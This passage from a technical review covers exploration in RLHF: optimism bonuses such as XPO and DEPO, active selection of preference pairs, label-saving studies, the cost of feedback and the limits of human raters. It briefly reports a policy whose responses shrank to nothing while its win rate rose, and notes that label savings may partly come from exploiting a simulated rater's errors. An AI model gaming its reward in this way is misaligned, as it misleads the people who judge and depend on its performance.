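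The matching measure of performance is *preference regret*, which in each round is the probability that the best policy would beat the sampler minus the probability that the current policy would. It can be tiny even when the loss in reward is large. In the second three-response example, with r_max = 10, always choosing y₂ loses 2 in reward but gives a preference regret of only 0.0003 against y₀. Low preference regret is good evidence of high reward only if the sampler is strong enough to win a fair share of the comparisons. Li and Yan draw the same lesson about fixed partners.

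*Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* reports that SE-POPO was more sample-efficient than methods with and without exploration, in two common uses of RLHF and on public benchmarks. The settings in a preprint version, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), give some reason for caution. The experimenters tried five strengths for the bonus and chose among them by AlpacaEval score. For both XPO and SE-POPO, they also halved the bonus in the second round and set it to zero in the third, so the last round included no optimism.

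### Counting which comparisons are missing

None of these bonuses records which pairs raters have already compared. DEPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does. It represents each response by a list of features, taken from the internal activations of a frozen language model and compressed to 512 numbers. If ψ is the difference between the features of two responses, the uncertainty of the comparison is

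b = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where c is a scaling factor and V records past comparisons in the way that Σ does in REGIME. DEPO adds b to the estimated gap in reward before calculating the probability of winning, so its bonus is larger for comparisons unlike those already in the data.

In the first example from Li and Yan, suppose each response has one feature of its own, V starts as the identity matrix, and raters have compared y₁ with y₂ ten times. With c = 1, b has fallen to 0.31 for another comparison of y₁ with y₂ but is still 1.23 for comparing y₁ with y₀. The missing comparison therefore has the larger b, but the policy still has to produce y₀ before a rater can make that comparison.

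The theory for DEPO assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that rewards are weighted sums of d known features, and that there are finitely many candidate reward functions. The part of the preference regret due to exploration then grows as d√T, multiplied by a factor exponential in S, the limit on the size of the reward weights. SE-POPO was designed to remove this kind of exponential factor.

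Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for tasks in which the comparisons vary in every direction. It replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) plus a term that does not grow with T, where γ is the least variation in any direction. But they limit the length of ψ to 1, so the variation over all d directions adds up to at most 1. This means γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The second bound can therefore improve on the first only in its constants and logarithms.

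The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 with each method for three rounds, using a reward model as the rater. The table shows the results after the third round. The middle column gives win rates on new prompts of the kind used in training, judged by the same reward model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on similar prompts | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
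| DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 77.38 ± 0.62 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 78.41 ± 0.46 |
| SE-POPO | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 77.63 ± 0.49 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 78.39 ± 0.42 |

Every form of optimism beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by much more than the reported spread. In the other columns, most of the differences are about as large as the spread. DEPO also gathered more varied comparisons. On a measure of how evenly the comparisons covered the 512 dimensions, where 1 is perfectly even, DEPO scored 0.81, SE-POPO 0.77, XPO 0.75 and DPO 0.73.

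In a second experiment, programming tests replaced the rater, and the program that passed more tests won the comparison. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems in a held-out set and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems it led by only one percentage point.

DEPO's advantage depended on the strength of its bonus. On prompts similar to those in training, its win rate was 72.2% with a tenth of the default strength and 72.4% with double the default, no better than DPO's 72.5%. A bonus that is too weak leaves DEPO with little exploration, while one that is too strong apparently favours uncertain responses at the expense of good ones.

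### From the theorems to real models

A bandit is a language model with one prompt and very few possible responses, so a failure in a three-response bandit rules out a general guarantee. It doesn't show that language models usually fail this way. In the bandit, comparing y₁ with y₂ gives no information about y₀. A neural network may learn something about a response it has never shown to raters from comparisons of similar responses, or from answers to other prompts. This could let it avoid the failure, but it could also generalise wrongly, and none of these proofs establishes which is more likely for a trained network.

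The effect of β in practice can differ greatly from what the bounds suggest. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise a factor of exp(1/β) from about 22,000 to 3 × 10⁴³. When Zhang and colleagues varied β over this range for DEPO, adjusting the strength of the bonus to match, the final win rate on general prompts stayed between 92.1% and 92.8%. Their experiment did not measure regret, and it started from a model that could already write reasonable answers, but β was clearly not the main limit on performance in that setting.

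XPO's theorem comes closest to how people train language models. It covers prompts and responses written word by word, and Xie and colleagues say that it still holds when training uses a few large batches of comparisons instead of updating after each one. But it assumes that training finds the best solution to its objective. They acknowledge that the optimism term makes this objective non-convex, so training may settle on a worse solution, and they expect the problem to grow as β shrinks. The theorem also sets α using quantities such as C_cov that nobody knows for a real model, so experimenters choose α by trial and error.

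DEPO's practical version also departs from its theory, so the regret bound does not strictly apply to the program Zhang and colleagues tested. Calculating the bonus properly would require new responses from the policy throughout each update, so they calculate it on responses already sampled. They also replace the theoretical scaling factor with one based on the typical uncertainty of past comparisons.

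The advice about pairing responses is easier to apply to a real model, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO with two kinds of pair. When both responses came from the current policy, the final win rate on general prompts was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was −2.63. The worse result with the reference policy agrees with Li and Yan's second example, since pairing with a weaker policy makes the comparisons too easy. But drawing both responses from the current policy, which did better here, fails in their first example. The difference may arise because a language model's responses remain varied enough over three rounds for the important comparisons to turn up by chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test Li and Yan's own proposal, which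 pairs the current policy with its immediate predecessor.

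## How much labelling exploration saves in language models

The experiments with VPO, XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO measured how good a language model became after a few rounds of training. A developer who pays raters also wants to know how many fewer labels an exploring method needs than an ordinary one to reach the same performance. Two studies from Google DeepMind report that exploration cut the number of labels needed about tenfold. Another group found that randomly picked pairs of responses work about as well as pairs picked by an active method.

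### Two responses out of a hundred

In the earlier DeepMind study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla and colleagues had a small language model, Gemini Nano, write 100 responses to each prompt. An exploration scheme chose two of them, and a simulated rater picked the better one. After every 32 queries, they trained the reward model on the rater's choices and used it to help choose the next pairs.

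The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to a public set of human judgements. It scored both responses, then chose one at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Given the same pair twice, it chose the same response 62% of the time on average, about as often as a rater who picks the better response three times in four. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this noise mainly as disagreement between people.

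They compared four schemes:

- *Passive exploration* takes two responses at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- *Infomax* takes the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of reward models.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws two reward functions from the ensemble and takes the response that each scores highest, redrawing if the two are the same.

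In the four-trajectory example, infomax would compare C with D, and double Thompson sampling would compare A with B.

Both infomax and double Thompson sampling need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input, the index z, and computes a different plausible reward function for each value of z. Their version was an ensemble of ten small networks, and z selected which one to use. Training penalised each network for moving away from its own random starting weights, so that the networks would tend to make similar predictions where answers constrain the reward and keep their initial differences elsewhere. The ensemble predicted single answers about as well as one network did. It was much better at predicting several answers jointly, which requires capturing what one answer implies about the others.

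Double Thompson sampling learned fastest, needing about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this is because it selects for information about the reward, whether or not that information helps to find good responses. Boltzmann exploration was the best scheme without an uncertainty estimate, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

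One test prompt illustrates why the uncertainty estimate helps. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes ranked the wrong response higher, but its range of plausible predictions still included the right answer, and it eventually ranked the two correctly. The model trained with Boltzmann exploration still ranked them incorrectly after 40,000 queries.

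Dwaracherla and colleagues kept Gemini Nano fixed during these experiments. To test a reward model, they generated 100 new responses per prompt and kept the one it scored highest. The saving therefore applies to teaching a reward model to choose among responses that the language model could already write. The experiments didn't test what happens when the policy trains on the reward and begins to write differently.

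### Training the policy as well

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model too. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example responses but had not been through RLHF. Their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and each prompt supplied one query. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, so no person answered any of the queries. They compared four systems:

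1. *Offline RLHF* collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
2. *Periodic RLHF* does the same in rounds of 25,600 labels. Each round collects responses from the latest policy, then retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.
3. *Online RLHF* adjusts both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it samples sixteen responses from the current policy and shows the rater two of them at random.
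4. *Information-directed exploration* also samples sixteen responses, but shows the rater the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across 100 ensemble members.

The fourth system uses the infomax criterion with a larger epistemic neural network. Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the answers. The trained network can compensate for the random one on familiar responses, but the random networks make the members' predictions differ on unfamiliar ones. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

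Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the policy had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those would teach the reward model almost nothing about the right answer. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The ensemble still had its initial weights and had not learned from any answers, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates. A simpler rule could also do that, but they did not test one.

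Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work achieved two- to fivefold gains in label efficiency, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

This comparison combines three changes: online updating, an adjustment to the training rule and the choice of informative pairs. Offline RLHF collects labels only on the starting model's responses, so it has the same problem that Christiano and colleagues found when they gathered all their queries at the start. Online updating reduces this problem with or without careful selection of pairs.

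The adjustment, which Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*, stops online training from collapsing. Let p be the predicted probability that response Y beats response Y′. The basic rule weights changes to the policy's log-probability of Y by p − ½ and changes to that of Y′ by ½ − p, so the weights sum to zero. The nudge adds a small positive number ε to both weights. For example, if p is 0.7 and ε is 0.02, the weights become 0.22 and −0.18 instead of 0.2 and −0.2.

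Without the nudge, the win rate fell sharply partway through training. Returning to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but neither worked as well as the nudge. Online RLHF also needed a separate reward model. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the rater's choices, their best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but well below their online system.

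We have to compare the third and fourth systems to isolate the effect of informative pairs. Both update online, use the nudge and choose from sixteen responses, but only the fourth chooses the pair by its variance. The fourth also has a more complex network for its main reward estimate, though Asghari and colleagues report that it did not improve the other systems. They say online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they give a label saving only for the full system. If online updating with the nudge accounted for a fivefold saving, for example, choosing informative pairs would account for only a twofold one.

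The saving also depends on the baseline. Periodic RLHF did much better than offline RLHF in these experiments, and the many-round training that Lambert describes is closer to periodic RLHF. A developer who already collects labels in rounds can therefore expect a smaller saving than the headline figure.

Saving labels need not require generating more text overall. In the recipe Asghari and colleagues describe, the online systems generate 32 responses per label and offline RLHF generates four. The online systems therefore generate 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, while offline RLHF generates 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

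### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their system would need one million labels to match offline RLHF with one billion, a saving of 1,000 times. To obtain this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each system:

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the value of n at which the curve passes through 0.5, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If one system has a larger b than the other, the gap in labels between them grows without limit.

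The projection is very sensitive to the two values of b. The saving rises from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring system as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about the shape of two curves at numbers of labels that no experiment came close to. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one query each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times more than any offline run used. The formula also assumes that both systems would eventually win every comparison. But in the 2024 study, every scheme's performance appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. If the exploring system levelled off, its advantage would stop growing. If offline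 RLHF levelled off first at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

### Selecting pairs and steering the policy

Information-directed exploration chooses which of the policy's responses to show the rater, but it does not train the policy to produce informative ones. The policy trains on the main reward estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. The study therefore mainly tests query selection, although better feedback also changes the policy and so its later responses.

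Sampling more responses makes uncommon ones easier to find. If the policy writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time, a random pair has a 2% chance of containing one, a set of sixteen has a 15% chance, and the set of 100 in the earlier study has a 63% chance. But if the policy writes it only once in a million attempts, a set of sixteen has about a 16-in-a-million chance. Asghari and colleagues also sample each token (a word or part of a word) from only the five most probable, so a response that needs a less probable token cannot appear until training has changed the policy. Careful selection can therefore do little when the reference policy almost never writes the best response, which is the problem XPO and VPO were meant to solve.

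The changing policy may explain why infomax works well here but fell behind in the 2024 study. In that study, Gemini Nano kept writing the same mixture of good and bad responses, so infomax could keep learning about bad ones. In the newer study, training makes bad responses rarer, so more of the available information concerns responses the policy might give. This explanation is untested because Asghari and colleagues did not compare infomax with double Thompson sampling.

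### A study in which random pairs did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection with online DPO on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their selector first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using the same number of labels. A judge, either a reward model or a version of GPT-5, labelled the pairs and later measured the win rate against the starting model.

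The table shows the win rates when the aim was to make responses harmless, with the standard deviation over three runs. DeBERTa is a weak reward model, Beaver is one trained for safety, and Skywork is a strong general one.

| Judge | Language model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 ± 0.39 | 0.97 ± 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
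| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.79 ± 0.32 | 0.97 ± 0.00 |
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.76 ± 0.20 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
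| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.01 |

With the two stronger judges, Skywork and GPT-5-mini, active selection was never clearly better than random selection and was sometimes much worse. Each cycle of querying and training also took 181 seconds, compared with nine for random selection. The extra computing may be worthwhile when the rater is a scarce expert, but it makes little sense when the rater is a program that is cheap to run.

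Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model already writes useful responses, so a random sample contains most of what training needs. They say that active selection never meaningfully improved win rate, but in three rows of the table its average win rate was 0.19 to 0.23 higher than that of random pairs. The results for random pairs varied widely in those rows, so a few failed runs could explain the gap.

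Some runs did fail badly. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs, its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points with Beaver as the judge and 12 with DeBERTa, but it hardly changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make training more stable when the model is fragile, even if it doesn't improve runs that already go well.

Win rates can hide such failures. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 0.70. Asghari and colleagues likewise used one simulated rater for both training and testing. Their rater is much stronger, and they show a sample response that correctly solves a mathematics problem. But part of the label saving they measured could still come from exploiting the rater's errors.

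The selector in this study also differs from those at DeepMind because neither of its steps measures epistemic uncertainty. A prompt's responses can be unpredictable because it has many good answers. A large gap in implied reward means the policy is confident about which response will win. If the gap is 3, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the favourite a 95% chance, so the label is expected to provide at most 0.28 bits. Such a query is useful mainly when the policy is confidently wrong. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selector and larger models may behave differently. Their results are good evidence against that selector, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement.

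### Near-ties and large gaps

Better selectors can beat random choice, but researchers disagree about which pairs to prefer. In Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, the aim is to predict the winner of every comparison. Their simpler method picks the pair that maximises

width of the uncertainty − size of the estimated gap

Suppose the reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first pair's winner is already clear, since the gap is at least 1, but a method based only on uncertainty would still query that pair. The formula gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so Zhao and Jun's method would query the second.

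They prove that this can save many labels when a few comparisons are much closer than the rest. In their example, the reward has d independent features, and each comparison measures one of them. The reward gap is 1 in every comparison except one, where it is ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method based on uncertainty alone needs d/ε² labels, because it keeps querying every feature equally. Their method needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

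Zhao and Jun tested the method on an existing set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a linear reward model on the internal representations of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out judgements more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses from another language model. Scores from two larger reward models favoured the new method, although some confidence intervals included zero. As in the 2024 DeepMind study, the researchers did not train a policy on the learned reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final language model.

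In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) prefer pairs with a large predicted gap. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Like double Thompson sampling, one of their methods draws two reward functions, but it pairs the response that the first scores highest with the response that the second scores lowest, rather than highest. Another method picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. A large language model then labelled the pair.

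Both methods did better overall than random pairs, infomax and ordinary double Thompson sampling in tests of reward models and of language models trained on the resulting data. Melikidze and colleagues report that as little as one-sixth of the labelled data was enough to match the results of earlier, fixed rules for pairing responses.

A label can give the reward model new information, and it can give the policy an example of a good response beside a bad one. A near-tie between two responses is better for the first purpose, while a large gap in quality may be better for the second, even if the label is predictable. Melikidze and colleagues base their methods on earlier findings that the difference in quality between two responses matters more in training than their absolute quality.

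This makes it harder to explain why choosing pairs with large gaps failed in the study by Oh and colleagues. One possible reason is that their candidates all came from one small policy, so the pairs with the largest implied gaps may not have differed much in quality. A pool of 30 models produces both strong and weak responses. It also produces responses that the policy in training would rarely write, which query selection from a single model cannot provide.

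Choosing the prompts may also save labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs a problem in which sampling prompts uniformly at random will, with high probability, produce a policy that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount. The DeepMind studies choose only the responses, and Asghari and colleagues list choosing prompts as future work.

Selection has also helped with *process reward models*, which score each step of reasoning. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 actively selected examples did significantly better than one trained on 256,000 chosen at random from the same pool of over a million. The selected examples also produced a higher training loss, which suggests they were harder.

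### Comparing the studies

| Study | Rater | What learns | Compared with | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Gemini Pro reward model | Reward model only | Random pairs | About 40,000 | Tenfold saving |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Reward model and 9B policy | Offline RLHF | Up to 200,000 | More than tenfold saving |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Policies of 1.7B to 7B | Random pairs | Data sets of 10,000 | No consistent gain |
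| Zhao and Jun | Existing human labels | Linear reward model | Random pairs and four active methods | Batches of 50 | Higher accuracy |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large language model | Reward models and policies | Fixed pairing rules | One comparison per prompt | Similar results from one-sixth of the data |

The DeepMind teams measured how many labels each method needed to reach a given win rate, whereas Oh and colleagues compared win rates after equal training. A large saving in labels can look like a small difference in win rate. If performance follows the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted, with b = 0.1, ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 0.70 only to 0.76. Three runs might not reliably reveal such a gap. But this cannot explain the results with GPT-5-mini, where random pairs won by 7 points on one model and 19 on another.

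The tenfold saving in the 2024 study is the clearest estimate of how much query selection saves on its own, because every scheme used the same language model and candidate responses. The estimate applies to a small reward model choosing among 100 responses. For a policy that trains while labels are being collected, Asghari and colleagues provide evidence that informative pairs help, but they don't give a separate figure for how much.

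Real raters could reduce the saving further. A simulated rater applies one reward function with a known kind of noise, and the DeepMind reward models assume that same kind. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested its methods on robot-control tasks with both simulated labels and labels from many crowd workers. With simulated labels, its main method with active selection matched or beat the other algorithms on most of the 12 tasks. But no method did better with active than with random selection when the labels came from crowd workers, and none of the reward models predicted those workers' answers well. The methods assume a single rater, so they may have treated disagreement between people as uncertainty that more queries could resolve. Zhao and Jun did find an advantage with human labels, but those labels already existed, so nobody answered questions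 that an algorithm had chosen.

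## What informative trajectories cost, and whether people can judge them

Counting the labels that exploration uses leaves out the damage an agent does while producing a trajectory and the effort a person needs to judge it. The damage depends on where the agent acts. We know less about the effort, because a program answered the queries in most of the experiments described so far.

### Where the agent acts

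In a simulator, a crash uses up only computing time, though this can add up. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) teaches a simulated four-legged robot to walk in the way a person prefers, and trains a new policy from scratch for every ten queries. With the paper's settings, each policy takes nearly five million steps. A single real robot taking 50 steps a second would have to walk for 27 hours between batches of queries. Bad trajectories do so little harm in a simulator that it makes sense to generate them solely to learn the reward. An agent that seeks only information for choosing between policies can also compare C with D freely.

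A learned model of the environment, like ReQueST's, makes bad trajectories nearly as easy to generate. It suits the same approaches, provided that its training data is used for enough tasks to justify the effort of collecting it.

A language model takes about as much compute to generate a terrible response as a good one, and a terrible response does no outside harm if only a rater reads it. The rater's reading time matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues mention work in which raters chose among more than two responses, so that the time they spent understanding the context yielded more feedback. There is little reason to stop the agent from generating bad text, but it may rarely generate the unusual responses that raters need to see. This favours using a single optimistic policy and selecting carefully among many samples.

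A physical robot takes time to carry out each trajectory and can break, as Daniel and colleagues' robot hand did. Most of its trajectories need to be useful as well as informative, so a single policy that seeks both reward and uncertainty suits a robot best.

An agent on a live system might spend money, delete records or send messages to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. It also has to estimate the harm with the reward model it is still trying to improve. The four-trajectory example assumes that the exact damage from C is known, which may not be true for a real agent. The safest of the four answers is ordinary training, limited to behaviour that people have already checked. The agent can still seek information that would change its decisions, as long as it describes the options instead of carrying them out, as in the flight-buying example.

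### When feedback has a price

Krueger and colleagues give each observation of the reward a fixed price, c. In their version of the slot-machine problem, the player chooses a machine in every round and decides whether to pay to see what it paid out. Unseen payouts still count towards the total. Over n rounds, the expected regret is

E[(μ* − R₁ + cQ₁) + (μ* − R₂ + cQ₂) + … + (μ* − Rₙ + cQₙ)]

where μ* is the average payout of the best machine, Rₜ is the payout in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the player pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

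The best strategy is to pay for an answer every round up to some point, then never pay again. A player who doesn't pay learns nothing, so they face the same decision in the next round with less time left to use an answer. If an answer wasn't worth its price before, it can't be worth it now.

The price also makes worst-case regret grow faster, as n^(2/3) over n rounds instead of the n^(1/2) possible when payouts are visible. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. The difference comes from machines that are almost equally good. When payouts are visible, playing the slightly worse machine loses almost nothing, but here the player pays c for every observation needed to tell the machines apart.

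Optimism and Thompson sampling can't decide when to pay for feedback, so an agent that explores with either needs a separate rule for that. Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that both methods temporarily treat the environment as known and choose the best action in it, and paying for information about a known environment is always a waste. In the four-trajectory example, an agent that draws u = 2 will follow B but has no reason to pay a rater to confirm that value.

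Krueger and colleagues propose one, which Schulze and Evans adapt to tasks with many episodes. The agent asks as long as

c × m < E × (Q_max − V)

where m stands for the number of answers needed to change its mind, E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is the highest return the evidence still allows, and V is the return of the best policy it knows.

Schulze and Evans imagine a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. Suppose it would take 20 more evaluations to change the choice of treatment, and the other treatment could be worth at most £100 more per patient. The evaluations would cost £100,000, so they would be worthwhile only if more than 1,000 patients remained to be treated. If the possible benefit were £50, more than 2,000 patients would have to remain.

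In 10,000-round experiments by Krueger and colleagues, their rule never quite beat the alternatives but was more robust to changes in the penalty for asking about rewards. In one small environment with a high penalty, never asking did remarkably well. They note that an agent need not ask about the reward of a state it will pass through whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess, which supports seeking only information that could change a decision.

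Exact planning automatically accounts for the penalty for asking questions, but approximate planning can ask too few. Schulze and Evans adapted an existing method that simulates possible futures and found that it asked far too few questions. They suspect a vicious circle in which the simulated agent didn't use the answers it received, so asking looked pointless, and the real agent then collected too few answers to improve the simulations. When they let the simulated agent learn from its answers, the method was close to optimal on small problems.

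The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues also penalizes each question, but it weighs the penalty against information gain and ignores how much time is left. A robot would therefore ask as many questions with ten plates left to carry as with ten thousand.

These methods count the cost of each answer but not the cost of the bad behaviour that may precede it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms should also count the opportunity cost of reaching a state. Including both costs can change which query is best, because a costly trajectory can be worthwhile if it saves enough answers. In the four-trajectory example, twelve answers about A and B were worth about as much as one about C and D. If the agent acts out a new pair for each answer and each answer costs c, the total is 2.4 + 12c for the twelve answers and 14.6 + c for the single answer. Comparing C with D therefore costs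 less when c exceeds about 1.1.

### Near-ties

A common way to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make is to ask about the pairs of trajectories for which their preference is hardest to predict. But when the reward model is accurate, these pairs have nearly equal returns, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that they are also the hardest for a person to judge.

Suppose an ensemble has two equally credible members. For one pair of clips, both members give the first clip a 0.5 chance of being preferred. For another pair, one member gives the first clip a 0.9 chance and the other gives it a 0.1 chance.

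| | Both say 0.5 | One says 0.9, the other 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Prediction for a repeat of the query, if the first clip wins | 0.5 | 0.82 |

A system that ranks pairs by the entropy of the average prediction scores both equally, but only a label on the second pair can show which member is right. That pair should also be easier for people to judge, because both members predict a clear preference.

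Clips with nearly equal returns can take many answers to rank reliably. If two clips differ by 0.1 in return, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one a 52.5% chance of being preferred in each answer. It would take about 1,100 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time, even though choosing the worse clip would lose only 0.1 in return. With a gap of 2.2, three answers would be enough.

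Raters can also be allowed to say that two clips are about equal. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, this option reduced the number of wrong answers. In their model, a rater gives this answer for two identical clips 46% of the time. Existing labels for close pairs may still be worth keeping, though that doesn't mean close pairs are the best ones to collect new labels for. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of text summarisation in which discarding low-confidence labels generally did not improve the reward model.

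Selecting pairs by information gain avoids near-ties only if the pool contains better pairs, and a settled policy may not produce any. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore generate trajectories that people can tell apart. Their system learns from the pairs that raters called indistinguishable, and rewards each new policy for behaving in ways that raters should be able to rank against earlier policies. This bonus has a weight of 0.6, and the learned preference reward 0.4. They report that the system needed fewer queries than earlier methods, especially when preferences were hard to discern. However, an easy comparison is useful only if the agent can't already predict the rater's answer, which may be obvious, as it is between B and D.

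### Unnatural trajectories

A pair can be far from a tie in theory and still confuse people. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows a query generated using information gain for a simulated driving task. In one clip, the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other, it drives off the road and then reverses. Katz and colleagues accept that the comparison is informative about avoiding collisions and staying in lane, but object that neither clip is realistic.

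Mindermann and colleagues also point out that when two bad behaviours differ in many ways, and each is better in some of them, a person may struggle to decide which is worse overall. Comparing C with D could be hard for this reason, because C does more damage but contains a feature that the rater may value. Mindermann and colleagues suggest asking people to adjust the weights of a few features at a time, though they tested this on simulated people.

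Katz and colleagues instead show only trajectories that would be optimal under some plausible reward. They draw many sets of weights from the agent's beliefs and choose the pair w₁, w₂ that maximises

p(w₁) × p(w₂) + μ × distance between w₁ and w₂

where μ sets how much the difference matters. The rater then compares the best trajectory for each set of weights. C and D would never appear, so the agent gives up some informative comparisons to keep its questions sensible.

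They tried this with 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 queries chosen in this way and another 75 as a test. For 14 of the drivers, a reward with one extra feature, learned from the answers, predicted the test answers 2% to 21% better than one with only the hand-coded features. One driver often chose cars that drove backwards, and the reward learned for that driver from the hand-coded features produced a car that began by reversing. Optimising each trajectory evidently doesn't remove all the strange ones. The study had no group that answered the unrealistic queries, so it doesn't show how many more mistakes people make on them.

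### Simulated raters and real ones

Recent tests with people are often small, and the raters may be unusually well prepared. In *CLARIFY* (2025) and *STAIR* (2025), two papers on preference-based reinforcement learning, the researchers did the rating themselves. For *CLARIFY*, they gave 20 or 100 answers per run about 1.5-second clips. At the speed of the raters in the 2017 system, 100 answers would take less than ten minutes. In one *STAIR* experiment, they gave 20 answers per task and could call two clips indistinguishable. In another, they shuffled the queries to hide which algorithm had produced each one. Shuffling guards against favouritism, but experts' answers can't show how people new to the task would respond when tired or puzzled.

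*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a larger fixed set of questions. In two of its experiments, people in three conditions labelled the same 500 pairs of short segments from a delivery task. Using the same pairs separates the effect of the conditions from that of the questions, but it can't show how people handle questions that an algorithm chooses as it learns.

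People who rate language models' responses often disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 73%, both between researchers comparing summaries and between raters comparing responses to instructions. If all raters had the same preferences and made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. The simulated rater in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study was at least that noisy. It is harder to tell whether people's errors follow the pattern that the simulations assume.

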